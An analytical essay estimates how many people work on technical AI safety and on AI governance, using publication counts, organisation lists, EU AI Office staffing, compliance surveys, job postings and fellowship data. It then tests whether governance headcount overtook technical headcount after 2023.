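The largest study of AI safety publications comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown's CSET. It found about 45,000 articles released between 2018 and 2023, about 2 per cent of all AI research, and the field grew by 312 per cent over the period. *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that ETO trained a machine learning model to recognise articles that fit a very broad definition covering safety, security and related concerns. ETO warns that the model sometimes includes articles it shouldn't. The count leaves out unpublished work and articles without English titles and abstracts.

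A later edition, ETO's *AI safety*, covers 2019 to 2024. It lists 11,829 articles with American authors, 21 per cent of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. In the earlier edition, 30 per cent of the articles, or about 13,500, had American authors. That number fell even though the later edition replaced 2018 with 2024, a much busier year, so ETO must have changed its data or its classification. The difference between the two totals is therefore a poor measure of growth.

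The articles confirm that McAleese missed places where people work on safety in ETO's broad sense. Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Georgia Tech, the Technical University of Munich and Microsoft are among the ten organisations with the most articles, but none is on his technical list.

Publication counts are a poor guide to how many safety researchers a company has. Google has 363 articles, Microsoft 326, Meta 124, and Bosch, which makes car parts and appliances, 93. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten, so each must have no more than the 76 articles of Baidu, which is tenth. Hardly anyone thinks they have fewer safety researchers than Bosch, but they publish much of their work on their own websites.

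*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tries to measure safety's share of each company's published research and has similar problems. A reader on the LessWrong forum listed several Anthropic publications that the analysis had missed, and its author agreed to add them. Another reader noted that companies don't publish most of their work on making language models more capable, while DeepMind publishes a great deal of science unrelated to language models. This makes DeepMind's safety share look low compared with that of other companies, which have much less of this other science to publish.

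### From papers to full-time researchers

ETO counts articles, not authors. Converting its count to a headcount would require listing every article's authors, removing duplicates, and estimating how much of each person's year went on safety. The time estimate would be the weakest step. Among 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, Leech knew of 37 (39 per cent) who worked on safety full-time. People who post there are unusually committed, so the share must be far lower among the co-authors of 56,000 articles.

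Another method is to estimate the work that goes into each article instead of counting authors. ETO's total comes to about 9,300 articles a year. If each takes between a quarter of a person-year and a full one, they represent 2,300 to 9,300 FTEs. If between a tenth and a half of that work bears on catastrophic risks, the result is 230 to 4,700 FTEs. The work per article and the share bearing on catastrophic risks are both guesses, and the upper end of the result is about twenty times the lower.

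ETO's 2 per cent is more useful as a stand-in for part of Leech's formula, which can also be written as

SR = SL × (C × CS + S).

The part in brackets is the share of AI research that helps with current safety. Setting it to 2 per cent leaves SL as the only value to guess. Using Leech's field size and the same range for SL, from a tenth to a half, gives about 170 to 1,030 FTEs.

This estimate may be too low. Two per cent of 84,000 to 103,000 academics is at most 2,060 FTEs, and if they wrote 9,300 articles a year, each article took its authors a combined ten or eleven weeks or so, which seems short for a research paper. Leech's field size is from 2020 and probably out of date, but some of the articles may also be brief or have little to do with safety.

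### Technical researchers in China

McAleese's technical list has 10 FTEs in China. ETO found 6,772 articles with Chinese authors between 2019 and 2024, more than half the American figure. The annual number of these articles grew by 365 per cent over the period, compared with 66 per cent for the United States. Tsinghua had 145 highly cited articles, more than any other organisation. Tencent had 162 articles in total and Alibaba 125, about as many as Meta.

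China's share of the articles was 12 per cent in this edition and in both earlier ones, including ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*. Chinese authors have a larger share of AI research as a whole. Their true share of safety articles is probably higher than 12 per cent because ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese.

If 12 per cent of all technical FTEs were in China, McAleese would have to list about 80 there instead of 10. With the same guesses as before about work per article and relevance, the Chinese articles represent about 30 to 560 FTEs, and even 30 would be three times McAleese's count. But ETO's definition is so broad that much of this work may concern ordinary reliability and security, and the number of Chinese researchers working on catastrophic risks could be anywhere in that range.

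### A wider technical total

| Group | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active organisations on McAleese's list | 604 | 604 | His 2025 count |
| Further staff at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI | 100 | 290 | Half or all of Glass.ai's 373, minus the 85 already counted |
| Further academics, including those in China | 40 | 900 | 170 to 1,030, minus the 130 already counted |
| Independent researchers | 0 | 80 | The "Other" row in McAleese's 2022 count |
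| Total | 744 | 1,874 | |

The range combines plausible guesses for each group, so it isn't a 90% interval. The academics account for about three-quarters of its width. Replacing Leech's field size with the highest guess from the article counts would raise the total above 5,000. A total that high seems unlikely, since half the work in ETO's very broad category would have to bear on catastrophic risks and every article would have to take a full person-year.

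## How many people work on AI governance in governments, companies and think tanks?

Organisations that focus on severe risks from advanced AI have roughly 220 people in governance roles, and three prominent public bodies have about 85 more. Policy staff at AI companies and researchers at general think tanks add at least about 50. Counts that include corporate compliance are much larger. The organisations in one 2024 survey expected to need about 6,600 people for what they call AI governance, though many would do it alongside another job and few would work on catastrophic risks.

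| Group | People | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations focused on severe risks | About 220, perhaps 90 to 150 of them researchers | September 2025 | McAleese's list, adjusted |
| Three public bodies, governance staff only | 85 | September 2025 | McAleese's list |
| The same three bodies, with technical and other staff | About 225 | 2025–2026 | Official total for the European AI Office, McAleese's for the other two |
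| AI company policy staff and general think tanks | About 50, probably many more | September 2025 | McAleese's list, very incomplete |
| Corporate compliance and risk roles | About 6,600 at the surveyed organisations alone | Spring 2024 | Average need multiplied by the number of respondents |

### Organisations focused on severe risks

McAleese's governance and research categories total 384 FTEs. Excluding the three public bodies (85), OpenAI and DeepMind (20), the broad institutes CSET and the Leverhulme Centre (45), and Open Philanthropy (15) leaves about 220. Adding LawAI's 28 staff, whom he didn't list, would bring the total to nearly 250.

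GovAI is the largest remaining organisation. McAleese counted 40 FTEs there, which matches the 40 full-time staff, permanent and visiting, that it had at the end of 2025. But that figure includes everyone who runs the office and the training programmes. Six more people were due to start in January 2026.

| Group at GovAI | Number |
|---|---|
| Research team at the end of 2025 | 17 |
| Research Scholars, visiting for a year, at any point in 2025 | 15 |
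| Talent team, which runs the fellowships | 4 |
| New operations staff named in the annual report | 11 |
| Executive director, chief of staff, operations director and people operations manager | 4 |

These groups can't be added together, because GovAI doesn't specify whether the 17 researchers include the visiting scholars. The last three rows list 19 people outside research. If all of them were there in December, 21 of the 40 staff were researchers or scholars. If the 19 include all six people who started in January, the number rises to 27. So GovAI had between 17 and 27 people doing research, or about 43 to 68 per cent of its staff. Applying that range to all 220 people gives roughly 90 to 150 researchers, although McAleese may have left out support staff at some of the other organisations.

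It seems right to include the scholars, though they are a borderline case. They spend a year doing research, and three former scholars moved into more permanent research posts in 2025. But GovAI also offers them the year to build their expertise and networks, which sounds like training, and Hilton excluded trainees. The three-month fellows are closer to trainees. GovAI gives their number as 74 in one place and 81 in another, a difference of less than two FTEs.

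Not all of GovAI's research concerns severe risks, either. Some of its researchers study how companies manage the risks of their most advanced models and how criminals or terrorists could use AI. Others have studied how AI affects the labour market and whether data centres are cheaper to build in the United Arab Emirates than in the United States. Hilton's definition would exclude most research like the labour market and data centre studies. GovAI doesn't publish how many people work on each subject.

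### Public bodies

The European AI Office was slow to reach its planned size. It was supposed to have more than 140 staff when it began work in June 2024, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). A year after its launch, data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* described a team of more than 100 experts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the total at more than 125 and reported plans to recruit 35 more by the end of the year.

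In 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, confirmed to a member of the European Parliament that the Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff. She said that over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, and that most of those had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

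Not all of the other 100 should count as governance workers. The European Commission includes administrative assistants in its total, and several of the office's six units promote or apply AI, such as those covering excellence in AI and robotics, and health and life sciences. The regulation and compliance unit does governance work, but the European Union's AI Act also covers matters such as labelling chatbots and deepfakes.

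| Public body | Governance FTEs, McAleese | Technical FTEs, McAleese | Official figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | 50 | 0 | More than 140 staff in 2026, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit |
| UK AI Security Institute | 25 | 50 | More than 30 technical researchers in May 2024 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 10 | 0 | Not compared |

McAleese's figure of 50 for the European office is a reasonable estimate of how many of its staff work on severe risks, but it is less convincing as a count of governance staff, because most of the safety unit is technical. Dividing the office in the same proportions as the UK institute would have put about 33 of the 50 on his technical list and 17 on his governance list. Either treatment is defensible, but he split the UK institute and not the European office, and this inconsistency affects his counts more than most of the corrections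 his readers suggested.

This comparison doesn't use official staffing figures from 2025 or 2026 for the British and American bodies. The last official British figure in the table dates from well over a year before McAleese's count and covers only technical researchers, so it can't be used to check his figure of 25 governance staff. McAleese lists all 10 people he counts at the American centre, a government body that tests AI models and helps develop standards, as non-technical. Some of its staff probably belong on the technical list, since testing is part of its job.

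The European figure may have risen since. On 28 July 2026, a few days before the office gained its full powers over AI companies, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. Three days later, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (AP, 2026) reported that an additional 38 people would begin monitoring AI companies. If these are new posts, the office now has about 180 staff, and the number supervising advanced models has roughly doubled. But 38 is so close to both 36 and "over 40" that AP may be describing much the same team.

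Critics think the office has far too few people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that the office should have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose AI models by 2030. That is about four times the size of the safety unit Virkkunen described.

The office also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a new lead scientific adviser, an Oxford professor, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Panel members aren't staff, and including them in a headcount would probably count many of them twice, since they have jobs elsewhere.

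The three bodies are also only a small part of government. National authorities share enforcement of the AI Act, and ministries and legislatures employ people who draft AI policy. Some of their staff work on severe risks at least part of the time, but they are hard to find because few civil servants have public staff profiles.

### AI companies and general think tanks

Anthropic has governance staff, although McAleese's list includes none. A member of its international policy staff spoke at a GovAI event in London in November 2025, and GovAI's 2025 fellows have gone on to jobs at Anthropic, DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. McAleese lists 10 people each at OpenAI and DeepMind, for a company total of 20. If Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI also had 10 each, the total would be 60.

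It is unclear which of these people should count. One member of a company's policy team might write its rules for when a model is too dangerous to release, while a colleague lobbies against a bill that would make such rules compulsory. Both influence how states and companies handle AI risks, but most people who want to know the size of the field would count only the first, and job titles rarely distinguish between them.

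Researchers at general think tanks move between subjects, so an outsider can't easily tell how much of a researcher's year went on AI safety and how much on, say, export controls. Using the Leverhulme respondent's figure of six for that centre and McAleese's figures for CSET, OpenAI and DeepMind gives 46, which is the basis for the 50 in the first table.

A wider search also risks counting people more than once. Markus Anderljung is GovAI's director of policy and research, an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security (a Washington think tank), and a member of an expert group at the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation). Someone working from web pages could easily list him three times. GovAI has also lent staff to the British government and the OECD, full-time in some cases, and those people could appear on two staff lists.

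Many people pass through the specialist organisations and then work elsewhere. About 60 per cent of GovAI's former fellows have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship. If that share holds for the 2025 fellows, between 44 and 49 of them will have such roles, slightly more than GovAI's whole staff at the end of that year. Some will stay at organisations on McAleese's list, but others will join governments, companies and general think tanks, where he is least likely to count them.

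### Compliance and risk staff in ordinary companies

In business, "AI governance" usually means making sure that a company's own use of AI is lawful, accurate and secure. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a professional body that certifies people in AI governance, surveyed people about this work in spring 2024 and received responses from more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories. The IAPP published the results with Credo AI, a company which also works in AI governance, as the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025).

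Of the organisations surveyed, 77 per cent were working on AI governance, including 30 per cent of those that didn't yet use AI. On average, they expected to need 9.8 people for it over the next 12 months. If each of the 671 respondents came from a different organisation, that makes

671 × 9.8 ≈ 6,600 people,

or about 17 times the 384 FTEs in McAleese's governance and research categories. And this covers only organisations where someone answered the survey. If 10,000 companies had the same average need, they would employ almost 100,000 people.

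The survey asked about people "tasked with" AI governance, so these figures are headcounts rather than full-time equivalents (FTEs). Half of AI governance professionals were in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. Almost every organisation expected to need people for AI governance, but only 8 per cent were recruiting an AI governance professional, so most must have planned to give the work to existing employees. If each person spent a tenth of their time on it, 6,600 people would come to 660 FTEs. The average is also higher than the typical need, because 78 per cent of organisations wanted between one and ten people and a few very large ones wanted more than 50. Extrapolating to other companies is even riskier because respondents to a privacy association's survey probably work at companies that take compliance more seriously than most.

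The case studies describe the work in more detail. Mastercard's team grew out of its privacy and data strategy functions. It screens the company's AI projects and concentrates on those that use personal information or could affect people, society or the company's reputation. At TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company, any employee can join the group that tests AI systems for weaknesses, so it would be hard to count the people there who work on AI governance, and harder to convert that count into full-time equivalents.

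In the *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, 74 per cent of surveyed organisations considered inaccuracy a relevant risk, 72 per cent cybersecurity, 63 per cent regulatory compliance, 54 per cent privacy and only 12 per cent national security. Sixty per cent said the European Union's data protection law influenced their practices, the highest share for any regulation, and 43 per cent said the same of the AI Act.

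This explains most of the difference in size. Any company that uses AI to sort job applications or answer customers has legal duties and a reputation to protect, so it needs someone to check the results. Very few companies have a reason to employ someone to work on the risk of losing control of an advanced AI system.

### Did AI governance roles grow by 17 per cent in 2025?

Stanford HAI mistakenly states in the web summary of *Responsible AI* (2026) that AI-specific governance roles "grew 17% in 2025". Zweifel-Keegan repeated the claim in *A view from DC*, a column for the IAPP, as evidence that the profession is maturing rapidly.

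A chart in the full chapter shows that the share of companies giving primary responsibility for AI governance to "AI-specific governance roles" rose from 14 per cent in 2024 to 17 per cent in 2025, an increase of three percentage points, or about a fifth. The share giving it to risk and compliance departments rose from 13 to 19 per cent.

Neither figure is a headcount. A company that moves responsibility from its data team to one new AI governance officer raises the share as much as a company that hires 50 people. A company that already had a dedicated team could double that team's size without changing the share.

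The increase might also be noise. The survey for McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) covered about 500 organisations, so 17 per cent is about 85 of them. If the previous year's survey was the same size, and both were random samples, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 7.5. The IAPP's earlier survey found no sign that corporate AI governance teams would grow significantly in 2025. The teams may still have grown as new rules took effect, but the 17 per cent isn't evidence that they did.

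### Should any corporate roles count?

The best candidates for inclusion work at the companies that build the most capable models. The AI Act requires those companies to deal with "systemic risks", including chemical and biological incidents, cyber attacks and loss of control. An employee who works out how her company will meet those duties is working on severe risks, even if her job title is compliance manager. It would be arbitrary to leave her out while counting the GovAI researcher who studies how companies should comply, or the official in Brussels who checks whether they have.

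The case for including some staff at companies that only use AI is weaker. In Stanford HAI's figures, 44 per cent of organisations considered autonomous or unintended actions by AI systems a relevant risk, and 29 per cent were actively trying to reduce it. Someone who limits what an AI agent can do inside a bank may develop methods that also help with more dangerous systems. But their aim is to protect the bank, so the objection to counting Leech's academics also applies.

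The definition of governance work also weighs against including most compliance staff, since they mainly apply rules that others have designed. Including them would also require a broader count of technical safety workers. If a lawyer who checks a hiring tool for bias counts as a governance worker, then an engineer who makes the same tool more reliable should count as a technical safety worker, and there must be a great many such engineers.

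Including everyone in corporate compliance would also make the total depend mostly on a guess, because nobody has measured how much of their work concerns severe risks. If all 6,600 people in the IAPP estimate worked full-time on AI governance and 1 per cent of that work concerned severe risks, they would add 66 FTEs. At 5 per cent they would add 330, almost as many as McAleese's governance and research categories combined. The sensible rule is to include compliance and risk staff only at the developers of the most advanced models, and only for the time they spend on severe risks. That probably adds tens of people, but the surveys don't provide a count because they don't separate those developers from other companies.

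## Did governance headcount overtake technical headcount after 2023?

Governance headcount did not overtake technical headcount after 2023, at least according to the published organisation counts. In McAleese's totals, technical safety workers outnumbered governance workers by 3 to 1 in 2022 and by about 1.2 to 1 in 2025. The gap probably narrowed, but by much less than those ratios suggest. Governance is larger only if it includes the people who test AI models for dangerous abilities, or if ordinary corporate compliance counts as AI governance.

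Nobody seems to have published a headcount to support the claim that governance overtook technical safety. One reader of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* thought governance was growing more slowly than technical safety, even in the last three years. But someone could easily get the impression of an overtaking, because McAleese himself describes non-technical growth as accelerating around 2023, the year the British and American governments set up their AI safety institutes. 80,000 Hours also moved AI governance and policy to the top of its career rankings at about the time that demand for policy skills rose on its job board.

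### How much of the narrowing is real?

The ratio of technical to non-technical FTEs is 1.31 in 2022 and 1.24 in 2025 if both figures come from McAleese's corrected 2025 lists and each organisation's staff is held constant. The first version of the lists gives 1.38 and 1.28. Most of the published change therefore comes from differences in whom the two counts included.

Holding staff numbers constant, however, leaves out any hiring at existing organisations. Using McAleese's 2022 figures where they exist gives a 2022 ratio of technical to non-technical staff of between 1.7 and 1.9. The ratio has probably fallen since then, but from a little under 2 to 1 rather than from 3 to 1.

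### Organisations founded since 2023

The claim is about the period after 2023, so the founding years on the 2025 lists are a more direct test. The table gives the current staff of the organisations founded in each year.

| Founding year | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs in three public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 136 | 88 | 35 |
| 2024 | 83 | 96 | 50 |
| 2025 | 24 | 11 | 0 |
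| Total | 243 | 195 | 85 |

The technical total includes five FTEs at the Prague group that McAleese had already counted in 2022 despite its listed founding year.

In 2024, the new non-technical organisations had more staff in total than the new technical ones. Over 2024 and 2025 together, new organisations of each kind added 107 FTEs. Three technical groups with 25 FTEs also closed in 2024, so the net gain was 82 FTEs for technical organisations and 107 for non-technical ones. These figures narrowly support the claim that governance overtook technical work after 2023, if "overtook" means that governance has added more people since then.

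But the result depends on a guess about the European AI Office, which accounts for 50 of the 107 non-technical FTEs added, although much of its safety unit is technical. Without the office, the non-technical gain falls to 57.

Public bodies (the European office, the UK AI Security Institute's governance staff and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation) account for 85 of the 195 non-technical FTEs at organisations founded from 2023 on. Advocacy groups, mainly Pause AI and ControlAI, have another 46, and whistleblower support and a company watchdog have 6. The remaining 58 are at new governance and research organisations outside government. Excluding public bodies from both sides, the new technical organisations have 193 FTEs and the new non-technical ones 110. The new governance work after 2023 was therefore largely government hiring, and independent technical groups grew faster than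 independent governance groups.

### Moving organisations between the lists

The two 2025 totals are close enough that moving a few large organisations from one to the other can change which is larger. McAleese's first version had 620 active technical FTEs and 489 non-technical. Removing the larger of its two entries for Apart Research leaves 580 technical FTEs, while his correction gives 604.

| Treatment | First version: technical v non-technical | Corrected version: technical v non-technical |
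|---|---|---|
| As published | 620 v 489 | 604 v 500 |
| Larger duplicate removed | 580 v 489 | 604 v 500 |
| Then, UK institute's technical staff moved to governance | 530 v 539 | 554 v 550 |
| METR and Apollo Research moved as well | 480 v 589 | 504 v 600 |
| Advocacy dropped, no evaluators moved | 580 v 410 | 604 v 421 |
| Advocacy dropped, all three evaluators moved | 480 v 510 | 504 v 521 |
| Only governance and research categories kept, all three evaluators moved | 480 v 484 | 504 v 495 |

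McAleese's published table doesn't name the organisations of the 11 FTEs he added later. The last three rows of the corrected column assume that none of these FTEs work in advocacy or forecasting.

In two of these rows, which field is larger depends on the size of Apart Research. Moving the UK institute's 50 technical staff puts governance ahead by nine if Apart has 10 people and technical safety ahead by four if it has 30. These differences are too small to support any serious conclusion, because most of the entries are one person's guesses from web pages.

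Removing the duplicate corrects a mistake. Advocacy should be left out of a count of AI governance work, since campaigning for a pause is a different job from designing a regulation, but it should be included when comparing all non-technical work with technical work. Either way, leaving it out makes the count less likely to show that technical work has been overtaken.

Counting the evaluators as governance staff is harder to defend. METR and Apollo build and run tests on AI models, which is technical research by the definition used in these comparisons. The argument for reclassifying them is that governments and companies use the results to decide what to permit. At least one count of governance staff did list Apollo's 20 or so employees as governance researchers. But interpretability research may also inform regulation one day, so a rule based on who might use the results would reclassify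 much of technical safety as governance.

The UK institute is harder to classify because it belongs to a government, but job advertisements give some independent evidence of what its staff do. Weronika Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) analyses the AI safety and security jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. The board lists the main skills each job needs. Of 215 postings at the institute, 54 per cent needed research skills, 33 per cent software engineering and 39 per cent policy. About a third of the policy postings also needed research, so policy jobs made up between 27 and 39 per cent of the total, depending on whether those postings are included. McAleese counted 25 of the institute's 75 FTEs, or 33 per cent, as governance. That is within the range, so his division looks about right and counting all 75 as governance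 looks wrong.

Classifying people consistently by the work they do would also move some from governance to technical safety. Splitting the European AI Office's 50 FTEs in the same proportions as the UK institute's staff brings the totals to 637 technical and 467 non-technical FTEs. Counting the Leverhulme Centre group that mainly does technical evaluation as technical would widen the gap a little further.

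If evaluators are nevertheless counted as governance workers in every year, governance overtakes technical safety during 2023, not after it. All three evaluators on McAleese's list date from 2023, so moving them doesn't change the back-projected figures for 2022, when technical safety leads by 386 to 294. With the evaluators moved, governance leads by 482 to 422 in 2023 and by 589 to 504 in 2025. The timing isn't reliable, because back-projection gives the UK institute its full 2025 staff in its first year. This is still the strongest case for an overtaking that McAleese's lists can support.

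### What if the count is wider, or narrower?

Organisation lists omit people in both fields. Including more company and university researchers raises the technical total to between 744 and 1,874. The governance total is about 380, excluding advocacy and forecasting. It covers the specialist organisations, LawAI, three public bodies, and the company policy staff and general think tanks that appear in the lists. Governance would be larger only if at least 360 more people, not on any list, were working full-time on severe risks in ministries, regulators, companies and think tanks.

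That is possible, since civil servants rarely appear in these counts. But the figure of 360 is based on the lowest technical estimate, and most government AI policy concerns other things, such as privacy or public services.

A separate American estimate suggests that McAleese missed many governance staff. An advocate with three years in the field went through organisations' websites and LinkedIn and counted 202.5 FTE researchers and 55.75 FTE advocates working on AI governance in the United States. The total of about 258 is more than half of McAleese's non-technical total for the whole world, even though it leaves out government employees, Epoch AI, and organisations devoted to recruitment or fundraising.

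By my reading of where organisations are based, McAleese lists roughly 175 to 195 non-technical FTEs at American organisations outside government. Replacing them with the advocate's 258 raises his itemised non-technical total from 489 to about 550 or 570. The technical safety total of 604 is still higher, but only by 6 to 10 per cent. The advocate's count includes a share of support staff, and because the list of organisations is unpublished, outsiders can't check how much broad think-tank work it also includes. An equally thorough search for technical researchers would surely find more of them too, as Glass.ai's did at the AI companies.

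Counting only part of technical safety work can also put governance ahead. *PSA*, a forum post from June 2026, argues that almost nobody works directly on how to align superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. The two people who wrote it work on AI safety but say they don't work on alignment. They accept that much of the field aims at the same goal indirectly. Someone replying to *PSA* defined direct alignment work more broadly, to include interpretability and ways of supervising very capable systems, and put the number at "a few hundred people".

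The few hundred technical researchers who work on the central problem may well be fewer than the 384 FTEs in McAleese's governance and research categories. But that comparison would be unfair, because the governance count includes everyone who studies anything relevant.

| Definition | Technical | Governance or non-technical | Larger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on McAleese's corrected lists | 604 | 500 | Technical |
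| Only his governance and research categories against all technical work | 604 | 384 | Technical |
| His corrected lists, with evaluators as governance | 504 | 600 | Non-technical |
| Direct alignment research against his governance and research categories | A few hundred | 384 | Unclear |
| Severe risks, including companies, universities and public bodies | 744–1,874 | About 380, probably many more | Probably technical |
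| Severe-risk researchers against everyone assigned to AI governance in surveyed businesses | 744–1,874 | About 6,600 | Governance |

Governance is far ahead in the last row only because that row counts corporate compliance staff but not the engineers who make ordinary business AI more reliable.

### What do job advertisements suggest?

Job postings are a separate check on the direction of growth. In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, 43 per cent of postings needed research skills, 24 per cent policy and 21 per cent software engineering. These shares overlap, and "research" includes policy research. Of the 890 policy postings, 414 also needed research skills.

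Zurek doesn't divide the postings into technical and governance jobs, but her figures allow a rough estimate. Research or software engineering was needed in 1,967 postings. Subtracting the 414 that combined research with policy leaves 1,553. A few software engineering jobs also involved policy but not research, probably no more than about 100. So there were around 1,450 to 1,550 technical jobs and 890 with a policy element, a ratio of between 1.6 and 1.7 to 1. Including information security jobs would increase the technical total.

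The mix depends a lot on the employer.

| Employer | Postings | Policy skills |
|---|---|---|
| Public institutions other than the UK institute | 171 | 75% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | 39% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | 30% |
| Universities | 229 | 22% |
| AI companies | 645 | 14% |

These categories cover fewer than half of the postings, because Zurek left out many organisations that were hard to classify. The breakdown fits the founding-year figures, in which public bodies were the main source of new governance work. Of 349 postings for leadership jobs, 34 per cent needed policy skills and only 9 per cent research skills, so judging the field by its leadership hiring would make it seem much less technical than it is.

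The postings are grouped into a single three-year period, so they can't show whether the ratio changed. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (80,000 Hours, 2025) tracks changes from 2023 to early 2025. AI-related jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board averaged 63 a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024. Demand for policy skills increased after mid-2023 and stayed high through 2024, but research remained the most common skill throughout.

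This is decent evidence that governance hiring picked up at about the right time. It's weaker evidence that governance grew as a share of the field, because 80,000 Hours chooses which jobs to list and had just made governance its top recommendation. 80,000 Hours also says it got better at finding jobs over the period. Postings are also hard to convert into headcounts. Anthropic had 253 postings, six times the number of safety FTEs McAleese counted there, and some of those jobs were in security or weren't safety research. A public body with high turnover might advertise the same post three times.

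### Fellowships and surveys

Fellowships suggest who will enter the field next, and technical programmes have had many more fellows than governance ones. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers 647 participants and alumni of nine programmes. Three mainly technical programmes (MATS, Apart and PIBBSS) had 301 fellows, and three mainly governance programmes (GovAI, Talos and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) had 192. That is about 1.6 to 1, close to the ratio for job postings. Another 151 were at ERA and Pivotal, which take both kinds of fellow, and a few people appear under more than one programme.

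The sample includes only people who list a fellowship on LinkedIn, and the programmes differ in length and age, so the two ratios may be similar by chance. Clay estimated that around 80 per cent of fellows stayed in AI safety, but didn't say how many went into technical work or governance. Without that split, we can't tell from the data whether technical fellows later move into policy jobs, which is one way governance headcount could grow faster than governance training programmes.

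The newer programmes look even more technical. One estimate from the spring is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026, compared with a number in the mid-hundreds for governance and policy programmes. If that number is about 500, there will be four or five technical fellows for each governance fellow. Many fellows will not find full-time work in the field, but governance programmes would need to place a far higher share of theirs to keep the present ratio of technical to governance staff.

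MATS has grown from 15 scholars to 175 fellows, according to the podcast BlueDot Stories. MATS co-director Ryan Kidd wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* in November 2025 that deployed research talent was growing by 25 per cent a year, more slowly than applications. Growth at that rate from 300 people in 2022 would give 586 in 2025, almost the same as McAleese's rounded technical total. The match shouldn't count as independent confirmation, because Kidd gave McAleese data for McAleese's lists.

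No survey since 2023 seems to have published a breakdown of what kind of work people in the field do, which would be better evidence than any of this. The closest is a survey of attendees at an invitation-only meeting on existential risk in February 2026, which asked where significantly more resources should go. The 58 respondents could each choose up to three areas. Advocacy was among the most popular choices, as was policy and governance, while 15 per cent chose technical safety research, which came tenth of 14. These answers reflect what respondents thought the field needed more of, and someone who thought governance had already overtaken technical work would have had less reason to favour governance.
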